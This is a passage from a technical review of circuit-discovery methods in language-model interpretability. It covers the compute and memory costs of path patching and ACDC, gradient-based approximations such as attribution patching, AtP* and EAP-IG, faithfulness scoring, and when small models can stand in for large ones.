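GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's parameters, but it has more edges because it has more heads. In every row, the number of edges is about one and a half times the square of the number of heads. This is three times the number of pairs of heads, because an edge can lead into a head's queries, keys or values. (Bayat Makou and colleagues gave smaller counts for Pythia because they treated these three inputs as one.) By the same rule, Chinchilla has about 39 million edges.

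These counts are too high for models with grouped-query attention. The figure for Llama-3-8B includes separate key and value edges for every head, but in this model four heads share each set of keys and values. Only about half of the edges are distinct, so a search that accounted for the sharing would need about half as many tests.

Wu and Barez wanted to explain how a model answers one particular prompt, so they also timed ACDC on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. It took about five hours on an A100, the generation of graphics processor before the H100. Gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds on the same task, and they left ACDC out of the rest of their study because it was too slow.

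The earlier estimates are very optimistic compared with this measurement. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads, which makes about 810,000 edges. Wu and Barez count two runs of the model per edge, so the search made about 1.6 million runs, at around 90 per second. With 770 million parameters and a 15-token prompt, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 would finish in 75 seconds at the speed assumed above. The measured search took about 240 times as long on an A100, far more than the difference in speed between the two GPUs can explain.

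Most of the gap probably comes from running one short prompt at a time, which leaves a modern processor mostly idle. Running 100 prompts together uses the processor much more fully, and so does running a larger model, because each run involves more work. The hours given for Chinchilla are therefore best read as lower limits. A well-written program might come close to them, but a simple one would take much longer.

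ACDC is also harder to speed up with more processors. Removing an edge changes the graph used in the next test, so the tests have to run in order. A search in Chinchilla would take about 79 million runs. Even at 90 runs per second, that would be ten days for one prompt, and Chinchilla would probably run more slowly because it is 90 times the size of GPT-2 Large.

Wang and colleagues' circuit also specifies the token position at which each head acts. Distinguishing positions multiplies the number of edges by the length of the prompt, because the residual stream keeps the positions separate. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares several methods without splitting components by position, partly because ACDC would take impractically long to do so.

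### Memory and shared hardware

The model has to fit in memory before any of these tests can start. At the usual two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Small's weights take up a quarter of a gigabyte and Chinchilla's take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so Chinchilla needs at least two, and more in practice to leave room for the stored activations. A researcher with one processor can wait a week for a long search to finish, but can't efficiently run a model that doesn't fit in memory.

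For mixture-of-experts models, memory is usually the larger problem. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its published configuration has 61 layers of 128 heads. The formulas give these estimates for the same 100 prompts of 15 tokens:

| | Chinchilla | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 671 billion |
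| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 37 billion |
| Pairs of heads | 12.9 million | 30.0 million |
| Hours to test five groups of receivers | 6 | 5 |
| Hours to test every pair | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Memory for the weights at two bytes each | 140 GB | 1,340 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times the size of Chinchilla, but a backward search would need slightly less computation because the model uses about half as many parameters per token. Its weights would fill at least 17 H100s, or nine at one byte per weight, the format DeepSeek uses. All of these GPUs have to be available for the whole experiment, even if it needs only a few hours of computation. The estimates are also more optimistic for this kind of model, because different tokens use different experts and a small batch of prompts may leave each expert with very few tokens to process.

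These counts cover only the attention heads. Most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are in the experts, and tracing a circuit through them would require testing many more components.

Researchers can get around the memory problem by sharing hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own processors. A researcher writes an experiment with the group's software library, NNsight, which extends PyTorch. NNsight records which activations to read or replace, and in what order, in an "intervention graph" instead of running the experiment immediately. It then sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out these steps while running the model.

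Separating the experiment from the system that runs the model lets several people share one loaded copy, so none of them has to pay for 17 idle processors.

A backward search in DeepSeek-V3 would still take about 78,000 runs for each pair of prompts, on processors shared with other users. A shared service is therefore better suited to testing a short list of heads than to searching the whole model.

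## Cheaper substitutes for path patching and what they miss

Researchers can avoid most of the runs that path patching needs by estimating effects from gradients, which takes a handful of passes through the model however many components it has. Alternatively, they can discard unpromising heads first and patch only the rest. Gradient estimates are good at finding important individual components in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They are less reliable for the connections between components, which path patching measures. The published comparisons with exact patching also used models much smaller than Chinchilla.

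### One gradient instead of millions of runs

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces each patched run with a straight-line estimate. Write m(a) for the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the clean prompt unchanged. Exact patching computes m(a′) − m(a), where a′ is the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. A Taylor expansion turns this difference into

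m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) · g + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a)

Here g is the gradient, or how fast the metric changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′ for every component. A single backward pass from the metric goes through the whole model, so it gives g for every component too. These three passes are enough to score everything. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, whereas patching every neuron in Chinchilla at every position of one long prompt would take 2.7 billion.

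The estimate is exact only if the metric is linear in the activation. That is a fair assumption for a small component, because patching it barely changes the model's behavior. Kramár and colleagues are less sure about whole layers, because patching them causes a larger change, and they suggest ordinary patching instead. Models have few enough layers to test one by one, unless the prompt is long and each position needs its own test.

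### How a saturated softmax misleads the estimate

The straight-line assumption fails badly for some queries and keys. Here is an invented example. A name mover head attends only to "Mary" and "John", and it adds 4 times its attention to "Mary" to the logit difference. With two tokens, the softmax gives

attention to "Mary" = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

where s is how much better the head's query matches "Mary" than "John". The corrupted prompt supplies a query that prefers "John".

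| | s | Attention to "Mary" | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean query | 6 | 0.9975 | 3.99 |
| Corrupted query | −2 | 0.1192 | 0.48 |

Patching the query lowers the logit difference by 3.51. Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean value, which is 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. Multiplying this slope by the change in s, −8, gives an estimate of −0.08, which misses 98% of the effect.

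At s = 6 the softmax is saturated, meaning the head's attention is so concentrated that a small change in the query has almost no effect. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss the effect of a larger one. Such errors could hide central parts of a circuit, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which act by changing the name movers' queries.

### AtP\*: two repairs

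Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of heads in Pythia-12B one at a time and compared the true ranking with the estimated one. Many of the important nodes that attribution patching had ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patching changed the attention a lot. (A node here is one such vector, or one neuron, at one token position.)

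Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

estimated effect = (change in attention) · (gradient of the metric with respect to attention)

In the example above, the attention changes by −0.8783 and the gradient is 4, so the estimate is −3.51. This estimate is exact because everything after the softmax was linear, but in a real model later layers still introduce some error. Recomputing the attention for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

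The second repair deals with cancellation, where a small error in one part of an effect can cause a large error in the total. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly but also causes a later layer to lower it by 1.8, for a true total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero. Kramár and colleagues call this GradDrop. The score is then

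score = (sum of the absolute estimates over all L passes) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the passes blocks the node's own layer. In a 36-layer model, the pass that blocks the interfering layer would give the neuron an estimate of 2.0, the pass that blocks its own layer would give 0, and the other 34 would each give 0.02. The score would then be 2.68 / 35, or about 0.08, which is still too low but is four times the original estimate and moves the neuron up the ranking.

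GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For Chinchilla, that would be 80 passes, or about 40 with reuse. The evidence that cancellation is the problem is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect effects.

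### Checking the candidates, and bounding what is left

The estimates still need checking after either repair. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the nodes by estimated effect and then actually patching them, starting from the top. Each check takes one run. This removes components that the estimate overrated, but it can still miss an important node that was ranked too low to be checked.

Checking only the top 1,000 candidates could save a lot of work, since it takes 1,000 runs plus the few passes for the estimate. In Pythia-12B, a 15-token IOI prompt has 86,400 nodes (36 layers of 40 heads, with four nodes per head at every token), so this is about a ninetieth of the work of exhaustive patching. A 7-token prompt about Barcelona and Spain has about 5.2 million neuron nodes, which brings the fraction down to about a five-thousandth.

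Those are upper limits, because they assume that the ranking puts the important nodes near the top. To measure the real saving, Kramár and colleagues worked out the true ranking and counted how many runs each method needed to check all of the K most important nodes. Finding a node that the estimate ranks 10,000th takes 10,000 runs. They present the results as curves for different values of K, not as a single speed-up factor. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed far fewer runs than methods that patched nodes in random order or in groups, and AtP\* usually needed fewer still. The number of runs fell again when they required only 90% of the important nodes, so only a small minority of those nodes were badly misranked.

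The IOI and city prompts may have been unusually favourable, because each pair differs in one clear respect. The estimates were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text. Averaging over many prompt pairs helped with cancellation, because cancellation rarely affects the same node on every prompt. For many prompts, the paper recommends the attention repair alone for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

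A researcher working on a new model can't know the true ranking. For that situation, Kramár and colleagues proposed a statistical bound on what the search has missed:

1. Set aside the top candidates, say the first 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of nodes together, one subset per run.
3. For each remaining node, compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with the average for subsets that do not.
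4. Use a significance test to find the smallest threshold that all the remaining nodes' effects fall below at a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

Every run provides some information about every node, so computing the bound can take much less work than testing the nodes one at a time. The bound assumes the effects of nodes patched together roughly add up. Backup name movers violate that assumption, because disabling a name mover and its backup together does much more damage than disabling either alone.

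The study measured the ranks of effects, not their sizes, so it does not show how close the estimated effects are to the real ones. It also scored nodes one at a time, so it does not show which important nodes act on which others, and path patching was meant to find that out.

### Edge attribution patching

Attribution patching extends easily to connections. Each component reads a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the value travelling along a connection is simply the sender's output. Syed and colleagues used this in 2023 to define edge attribution patching (EAP):

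effect of sender on receiver ≈ (change in the sender's output) · (gradient at the receiver's input)

The same three passes supply both factors for every connection. In Chinchilla, they would replace the 26 million runs per prompt pair needed to path-patch every pair of heads. However, EAP counts only the direct link between two heads, because it treats each MLP layer as a separate component. Wang and colleagues' path patching also lets a change pass through any MLP layers between the heads.

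EAP inherits the saturation problem, since many connections lead into queries and keys. Hanna and colleagues (2024) addressed it with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only on the clean prompt, EAP-IG takes it at several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts and averages the results. If z and z′ are the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the model) of the two prompts, step k of n uses

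z′ + (k/n)(z − z′)

With n = 1, the only step is the clean prompt and the method reduces to EAP.

The name mover example shows why averaging helps. If s moves evenly from −2 to 6 as the input changes from corrupted to clean, five steps put it at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. The slopes there are 0.96, 0.71, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01, with an average of 0.389. Multiplying this average by −8 gives −3.11, much closer to the true −3.51 than EAP's −0.08. The last two steps are in the flat region and still pull the average down, but the others cross the steep part of the curve, where the attention switches.

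In a real model, s may not change evenly, because EAP-IG blends only the inputs and the model computes everything else from that blend. A blend of "John" and "Mary" is not a word, so the intermediate gradients describe inputs that the model never receives in normal use. The method needs a gradient calculation at each step, but the number of steps is fixed in advance, usually small, and does not grow with the number of connections.

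### Good rankings of components, poor circuits

These methods have worked well on small models. Syed and colleagues reported that EAP beat ACDC, which tests connections one by one, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. According to Wu and Barez, EAP-IG was the most effective method in the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which compared circuit-finding methods on several models and tasks.

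The method that does best in a comparison can still be inadequate. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG circuits in the larger Pythia models were far less accurate than ACDC circuits of the same size.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, had a similar experience with a simple coding task, in which a model reads a line such as "print(str(str(454" and has to close the right number of parentheses. They looked for a circuit for each version of the task in seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Edge attribution did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in preliminary tests, so they went back to exact activation patching. To keep the work manageable, they patched only attention heads and left every feed-forward layer in the circuit.

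This failure is a warning, but Rai and colleagues mention it in only one sentence of an appendix, without scores, so we can't tell how badly the circuits did or whether the problem grew with model size. They also set a high bar for the final circuits, at 90% of the model's performance on the right answer.

Rai and colleagues' other findings suggest why the task might be difficult for a gradient method. Most of the components they examined raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together, so the answer depends on small differences between large contributions. The models also contain redundant routes. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. They did not test whether either finding explains why edge attribution failed.

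Wu and Barez studied a harder case, finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. On astronomy questions from MMLU, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 387,000 connections in Llama-3.2-1B, or 26%, before its circuits did better than connections chosen at random. Taking more steps between the clean and corrupted prompts did not help. Single prompts are harder than whole tasks even for IOI in GPT-2 Small. With 1,000 connections, a circuit found from the full set of prompts recovered about 65% of performance, but circuits found from single prompts recovered less than half.

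They blame noisy gradients, which can't be averaged out over a single prompt. They also blame the scores for treating each connection as if all the others stayed clean, when running a small circuit corrupts nearly all of them at once. Exact patching of one connection at a time makes the same assumption. ACDC partly avoids it by leaving each discarded connection corrupted while it tests the next, which may be why its small circuits worked so much better in the Pythia models.

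Noise seems to be much of the problem. When EAP-IG failed to find a good circuit for an IOI prompt, Wu and Barez often found one by running it on a paraphrase. They turned this into best-of-N sampling, which generates several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On MMLU questions, it recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average with only 1.3% of the connections. So small circuits exist for these questions, but EAP-IG's ranking had failed to find them. Some of the gain may come from the selection itself, though, because with more candidates, one is more likely to give the right output by chance.

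### Faithfulness scores that go above 100%

Comparisons between methods depend on how they score a circuit. The usual formula has the same form as the one for patching effects:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (model − corrupted)

In this formula, "circuit" and "model" are the scores of the circuit and the full model on the original prompt, and "corrupted" is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. The formula works well for IOI, where corruption changes the score a lot. On general questions, the denominator can be close to zero. For one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. A negative score means the model gave the right option less probability than the average wrong one. A 5,000-connection circuit scored 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of about 2.15. The formula rates this circuit at over twice the model's performance,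 although only the circuit gave the right option more probability than the average wrong one.

Wu and Barez propose a score that penalises any departure from the model, in either direction:

1 − |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, with negative results counted as 0

The marketing circuit scores 0. The score is adapted from a measure in the MIB benchmark that also counts distance from the full model. Under the older formula, a circuit can score too well by leaving out unhelpful heads, as the 13-head IOI circuit did in GPT-2 Small. The newer formula removes that advantage, but it still can't show whether the circuit produces its output the same way the full model does.

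### Learning which connections to keep

Another approach treats the choice of connections as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each connection an adjustable number w between 0 and 1, called a mask:

value passed on = w × clean value + (1 − w) × corrupted value

Training adjusts only the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed. It rewards masks that preserve the model's predictions and penalises the number of connections kept. At the end, every mask is rounded to 0 or 1.

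This method deals with the weakness Wu and Barez identified, because it evaluates connections together during training rather than one at a time. It also works on fairly large models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, and found circuits that matched the model's performance with less than 0.04% of its connections.

Training the masks requires a separate run for every task, and memory for gradients as well as for the model. Lieberum and colleagues' objection to trained searches also applies, because with millions of masks to adjust, training could easily settle on a circuit that the model does not normally use. Running the finished circuit on new prompts shows that its connections are sufficient for the task, but a researcher still has to corrupt those connections in the full model to find out whether it depends on them.

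### Pruning heads before path patching

The pruning step that Andersen and colleagues run before path patching is the basis of a method they call Accelerated Path Patching. The first of its two scores, an ordinary pruning score, combines the size of a head's weights with its activity. The second, contrastive score replaces the activity with the difference between clean and corrupted prompts:

score = |weight| × size of (clean activation − corrupted activation)

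Induction heads rank high on the second, contrastive score because they respond only when the text repeats. Previous token heads behave the same way on both prompts, so the first score is needed to keep them; with the contrastive score alone, they would be excluded even when the circuit depends on them.

Pruning alone is a poor substitute for path patching. For the pronoun task in GPT-2 Small, path patching found a circuit of 5 heads. Contrastive pruning kept all five but needed 38 heads to match the circuit's performance, and ordinary pruning needed 87. Both pruning methods score heads by how active they are rather than by their causal effect.

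Pruning is more useful as a first step. Andersen and colleagues report that it shrinks the search space by 56% on average, but the paper elsewhere calls 56% the minimum, and its results for individual models and tasks average about 65%. The search then needs 59.63% to 93.27% less computation, with similar savings in running time. This is small compared with the saving from gradient-based methods, but every head in the final circuit has passed a real patching test.

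The results for IOI show what this costs in accuracy. Performance is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains.

| Model | Heads found by full search | Share of them recovered | Performance, full search | Performance, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21 | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-2 Large | 193 | 48% | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 56% | 76% | 76% |
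| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 74% | 61% | 62% |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the faster search missed almost half of the heads without losing performance, so those heads were probably unnecessary. But in GPT-2 Large, the missing heads mattered. The table shows no steady decline in recovery as models get larger, though four models from two families are too few to rule one out.

These figures use the full automatic search as ground truth, and that search covers only attention heads. Andersen and colleagues compared it with manual path patching on GPT-2 Small. It found 14 of the 15 heads in the manual IOI circuit and added 7 more, but for pronouns it found only 4 of 7. They did not repeat this comparison on the larger models, where their circuits also performed less well. The 74% recovery rate in Qwen2.5-7B therefore measures agreement with another automatic search whose circuit no one has verified. Both sides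 of that comparison omit MLP layers, so the method is unsuitable for tasks such as recalling facts unless someone extends it.

### Gradients without corrupted prompts

All the methods so far need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a different corruption can produce a different circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without them. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

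1. Write 100 examples of the task, each with five paraphrases, and average the gradients over the paraphrases. Features of the wording tend to cancel, while what the task requires remains.
2. Within each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the MLP as another. Use singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find the few directions that the 100 gradients share.
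3. Score each head by multiplying how consistently its block's gradients point the same way by the head's share of the common directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M by patching the top-ranked heads and measuring the change in performance. The method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and slightly better on some tasks within the first ten heads. On IOI, the top ten heads from both this method and EAP-IG all belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, so this test doesn't distinguish the two methods. Simpler scores based on the same gradients, such as their overall size, did much worse, which suggests that finding the shared directions is the useful step.

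The method needs less preparation than patching, but a researcher still has to supply paraphrases and a measure of success, and for IOI a logit difference already specifies a wrong answer. The method also ranks only components and leaves out the connections between them. Its gradient with respect to weights measures how performance would change if training adjusted the head slightly, which is not a direct estimate of what patching does.

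Scaling it up would mainly be a memory problem. A gradient has one number for every weight, so storing 100 gradients for a model of Chinchilla's size would take 14 terabytes at two bytes per number. Processing one block at a time would reduce this but would require more passes through the model.

### The largest models checked against exact patching

Several of these methods run on models larger than those on which anyone has checked their answers.

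| Method | Largest model checked | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and AtP\* | Pythia-12B | Exact patching of single nodes |
| Accelerated Path Patching | Qwen2.5-7B | Automatic path patching of heads |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Pythia-1.4b | ACDC circuits of the same size |
| Spectral Circuit Analysis | Pythia-160M | Exact patching of the top-ranked heads |
| Learned edge masks | GPT-2 Small | ACDC circuits |

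Rai and colleagues tried edge attribution on models of up to 7 billion parameters but published no scores, so their tests can't show how well it works at that size. Learned masks found working circuits in CodeLlama-13B, but this doesn't show that ACDC or path patching would have found the same connections.

Patching every head in Chinchilla on 100 short prompts would take about 0.6 hours on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Researchers therefore have little reason to leave the estimates for whole heads untested. They could use the patching results to check the estimates or to replace them.

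Connections are harder to check, since testing all 13 million pairs of heads would take four months. Path patching a sample of 10,000 pairs on the same prompts would take a little over two hours. Half of those pairs could come from the top of the EAP-IG ranking, to see how many of them are real. The other half could be drawn at random, but they would reveal little about what the ranking had missed. If it had missed 100 important connections among the 13 million, a random sample of 5,000 would have about a 4% chance of including even one. Finding them would require something like Kramár and colleagues' bound, which patches many nodes in each run, but they have applied it only to single nodes, not connections.

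## When a small model is a fair stand-in for a large one

Testing every connection in a large model takes a lot of computation, and a circuit from a smaller model could show which ones to test. In the clearest example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses the IOI circuit from GPT-2 Small to explain and correct GPT-2 Medium's errors on a different task.

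### Correcting GPT-2 Medium with a circuit from GPT-2 Small

The task was to name an object's colour. A prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. A solved example comes first to show the format. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-2 Small did too badly to be worth studying.

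Merullo and colleagues first repeated the path-patching search for IOI in GPT-2 Medium. They found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but the negative name movers behaved differently. These heads lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2 Small, whereas the only active one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name and lowers the logit of the wrong answer. This head had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other.

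They then traced the circuit for coloured objects in the same way. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is that three content gatherer heads, similar to those in Chinchilla, replace IOI's three S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads are also active in the coloured objects task, but they don't help because they attend to right and wrong colours alike.

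The IOI circuit suggested a fix for this. If the S-inhibition heads attended only to the wrong colours, the mover heads should attend less to those colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
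| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. As predicted, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

This is not a practical repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The improvement from the negative mover is also unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition heads provide better evidence, because their direct effect on the logits was too small to explain the improvement. They must have worked largely through other heads, as they do in IOI. This partly answers Li and Subramani's objection that the two tasks might share heads only because both need the same general-purpose parts, since the connection between the heads also works in both tasks.

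### A threefold step in size

GPT-2 Medium belongs to the same family as GPT-2 Small and is only about three times its size. Getting from GPT-2 Small to Chinchilla would take almost six threefold increases in size.

In a preliminary look at the two larger GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues also compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A prediction that the two tasks use the same heads would therefore have failed within the GPT-2 family, though a prediction about head types would have been more accurate.

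The task was also a favourable choice, because Merullo and colleagues picked it after noticing that it called for a strategy like the one in the IOI circuit. Only 3 of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's greater-than circuit were also in its IOI circuit, as were 4 of the 16 in its circuit for naming capital cities.

### Predict, then test

Merullo and colleagues ran the usual backward search in GPT-2 Medium, so the earlier circuit helped them interpret the results but didn't save any computation. In a larger model, a researcher could use the small model's circuit to shorten the search:

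1. Find the circuit in the small model using several samples of prompts, and note which parts change from sample to sample.
2. Before looking inside the large model, write down which head types it should have, which of them should act on which, and what results would count against the prediction.
3. Run the large model on the same prompts and shortlist the heads whose attention patterns fit each type.
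4. Path-patch only the predicted connections between the shortlisted heads.
5. Search part of the large model without relying on the prediction, to find what it missed.

The prediction should leave out layer and head numbers, because Trott found that even retraining the same small model can move a head to another layer. The fourth step is essential because attention patterns can be misleading, and may have misled Xu, who selected name movers in Pythia by attention alone.

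The last step could test every head's direct effect on the logits. That would find unexpected heads like GPT-2 Medium's helpful negative mover, but it would miss heads that act only through other heads, such as the duplicate token heads that Pythia-160m lacks and larger Pythia models have. Finding those also requires testing every head's effect on at least one group inside the circuit, such as the S-inhibition heads.

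Suppose, using invented numbers, that the small model has 200 heads, the large one has 2,000, and one forward pass of the large model takes as much compute as 100 passes of the small one. A full backward search tests every head's effect on the logits, at one pass per test, and on each of four groups of heads, at two passes per test. In the large model, this takes 2,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 18,000 passes for each pair of prompts.

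| Step | Cost in large-model passes |
|---|---|
| Full backward search in the small model (1,800 small passes) | 18 |
| Shortlist heads in the large model | 1 |
| Test 100 predicted connections | 200 |
| Test every head against the logits | 2,000 |
| Test every head against one group inside the circuit | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,219 |

The total is about a third of the passes needed for the full search. Nearly all of them are spent looking for what the prediction missed. Without that step, the total would fall to 219 passes, but the researcher could find only what was predicted from the small model.

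A failed prediction adds little compute. The partial search has already covered two of the five stages of a full search, so the researcher can run the other three and finish at 18,219 passes, about 1% more than a full search alone. The greater danger is accepting a wrong prediction because the tests were too loose or the partial search covered the wrong part of the model.

For whole heads, the saving in computation may not matter much, since a backward search in Chinchilla would take only hours. A list of expected head types could help more by saving the researcher's time, which was the main constraint in the Chinchilla study, though nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves.

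### Learning a map from one model to the other

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, automated the prediction. They start with an importance score for every attention head and MLP layer in the small model, and multiply the scores by a learned matrix W to get scores for the large one:

predicted scores in the large model = scores in the small model × W

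They train W much as Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on connections, by blending clean and corrupted activations in the large model. Here the predicted scores set the blend for each component. If W captures which parts of the two models correspond, it should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

Shao and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and combined the results into one score. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct method" means a gradient-based ranking computed in the large model itself. The last column is recalculated by subtracting the score of an untrained, random W, which was 0.25 in most cases.

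| Small and large model | Learned map | Direct method | Share of direct score | Share after subtracting the random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | about 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

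The 103% in the first row partly reflects a weak comparison. The learned map does about equally well in the 3B and 8B Llama models, but the direct method scores twice as high in the 8B model. In Qwen2.5, the map does little better than a random one, even when the large model is only two or three times the size of the small one. These are also the best results from several ways of training W.

Matching layers by relative depth may not be enough to transfer head positions. In Shao and colleagues' control experiments, a fixed map that did this scored 0.25 on all six tasks, the same as a random map. Shuffling the small model's scores reduced their main map's multiple-choice result from 0.48 to 0.27, so that map depends on which small-model components matter. On easy science questions, however, shuffling only reduced the score from 0.47 to 0.40. Much of the success there may come from components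 that are important for any task.

The method takes a lot of computation for a single task. To test W on a new task, Shao and colleagues trained it on 31,000 to 65,000 prompts from the other tasks, with the large model running throughout. Attribution patching takes only a few passes per prompt and needs no training. Training a map like W would be worthwhile only if researchers reused it for many tasks. The map also predicts only components, not their connections, so it could help with the shortlist but couldn't replace path patching.

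### Conditions for a valid proxy

In König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, a proxy model is one trained by the same recipe as the target model with far less computation. They are concerned with training experiments, such as whether adding mathematical text improves reasoning. Their central assumption is

effect of a change in the proxy = effect of the same change in the target

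The same reasoning applies to circuits if the "change" is an intervention such as corrupting the S-inhibition heads. Experiments on a small model can measure the left side very accurately without measuring the right side at all.

The small model must also be able to do the task. König and colleagues point out that nobody can study an emergent behaviour in models too small to show it. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version could not match answers to their letters, so it had no circuit for doing this. A researcher can look for a small model from another family that has the ability, but then the two models differ in more than size.

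Even when several small models agree, a test at the target's size is still needed. König and colleagues say that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish whether a result extrapolates. They cite one case in which developers successfully predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model using proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation. Most such predictions concern the average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. Nobody has shown that circuits change as smoothly, and the two largest Pythia models broke the family's pattern on IOI, which suggests they may not.

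A proxy should come from the same family as its target, because the same type of head can help in one family and hurt in another. Trott argues that researchers need to work out which design choices lead to which mechanisms. Until they do, the safest proxy matches its target on as many design choices as possible, including the training data and whether the model uses a mixture of experts. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts the later layers select. The output may then change because of the patched information or because different experts processed the token. A dense proxy doesn't route tokens to experts, so it can't help distinguish these two causes.

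### Post-training and long outputs

Most circuit studies use base models, which have learned only to predict text. Companies train their products further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason at length. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them, which would support using a base model as a proxy. But Li and Subramani found that a short final phase of training greatly reduced how much OLMo-2-1B depended on its IOI circuit. Whether post-training preserves a circuit probably depends on the task and the training.

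If a small base model and a large chat model have different circuits, either the size or the post-training could be responsible. Comparing base and chat versions at both sizes would separate the two explanations. A researcher who can't test all four models can still compare the small base and chat models. If their circuits already differ, the small base model is a poor proxy for a large chat model.

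Tasks that take many steps are harder to study by proxy. Barez and colleagues note that many studies judge a model's behaviour by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" in response to a harmful request. König and colleagues would call this a proxy for the outcome, and it may measure the wrong thing even when researchers study the model they want to understand. A model could begin with a refusal and comply later, or write 500 tokens of reasoning before reaching its answer.

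Small errors also build up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A large model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task in about 61% of its attempts, while a smaller model that is right 90% of the time will complete it in about 0.5%. The smaller model might have a working circuit for every step and still almost never complete the task, leaving few successful attempts to study.

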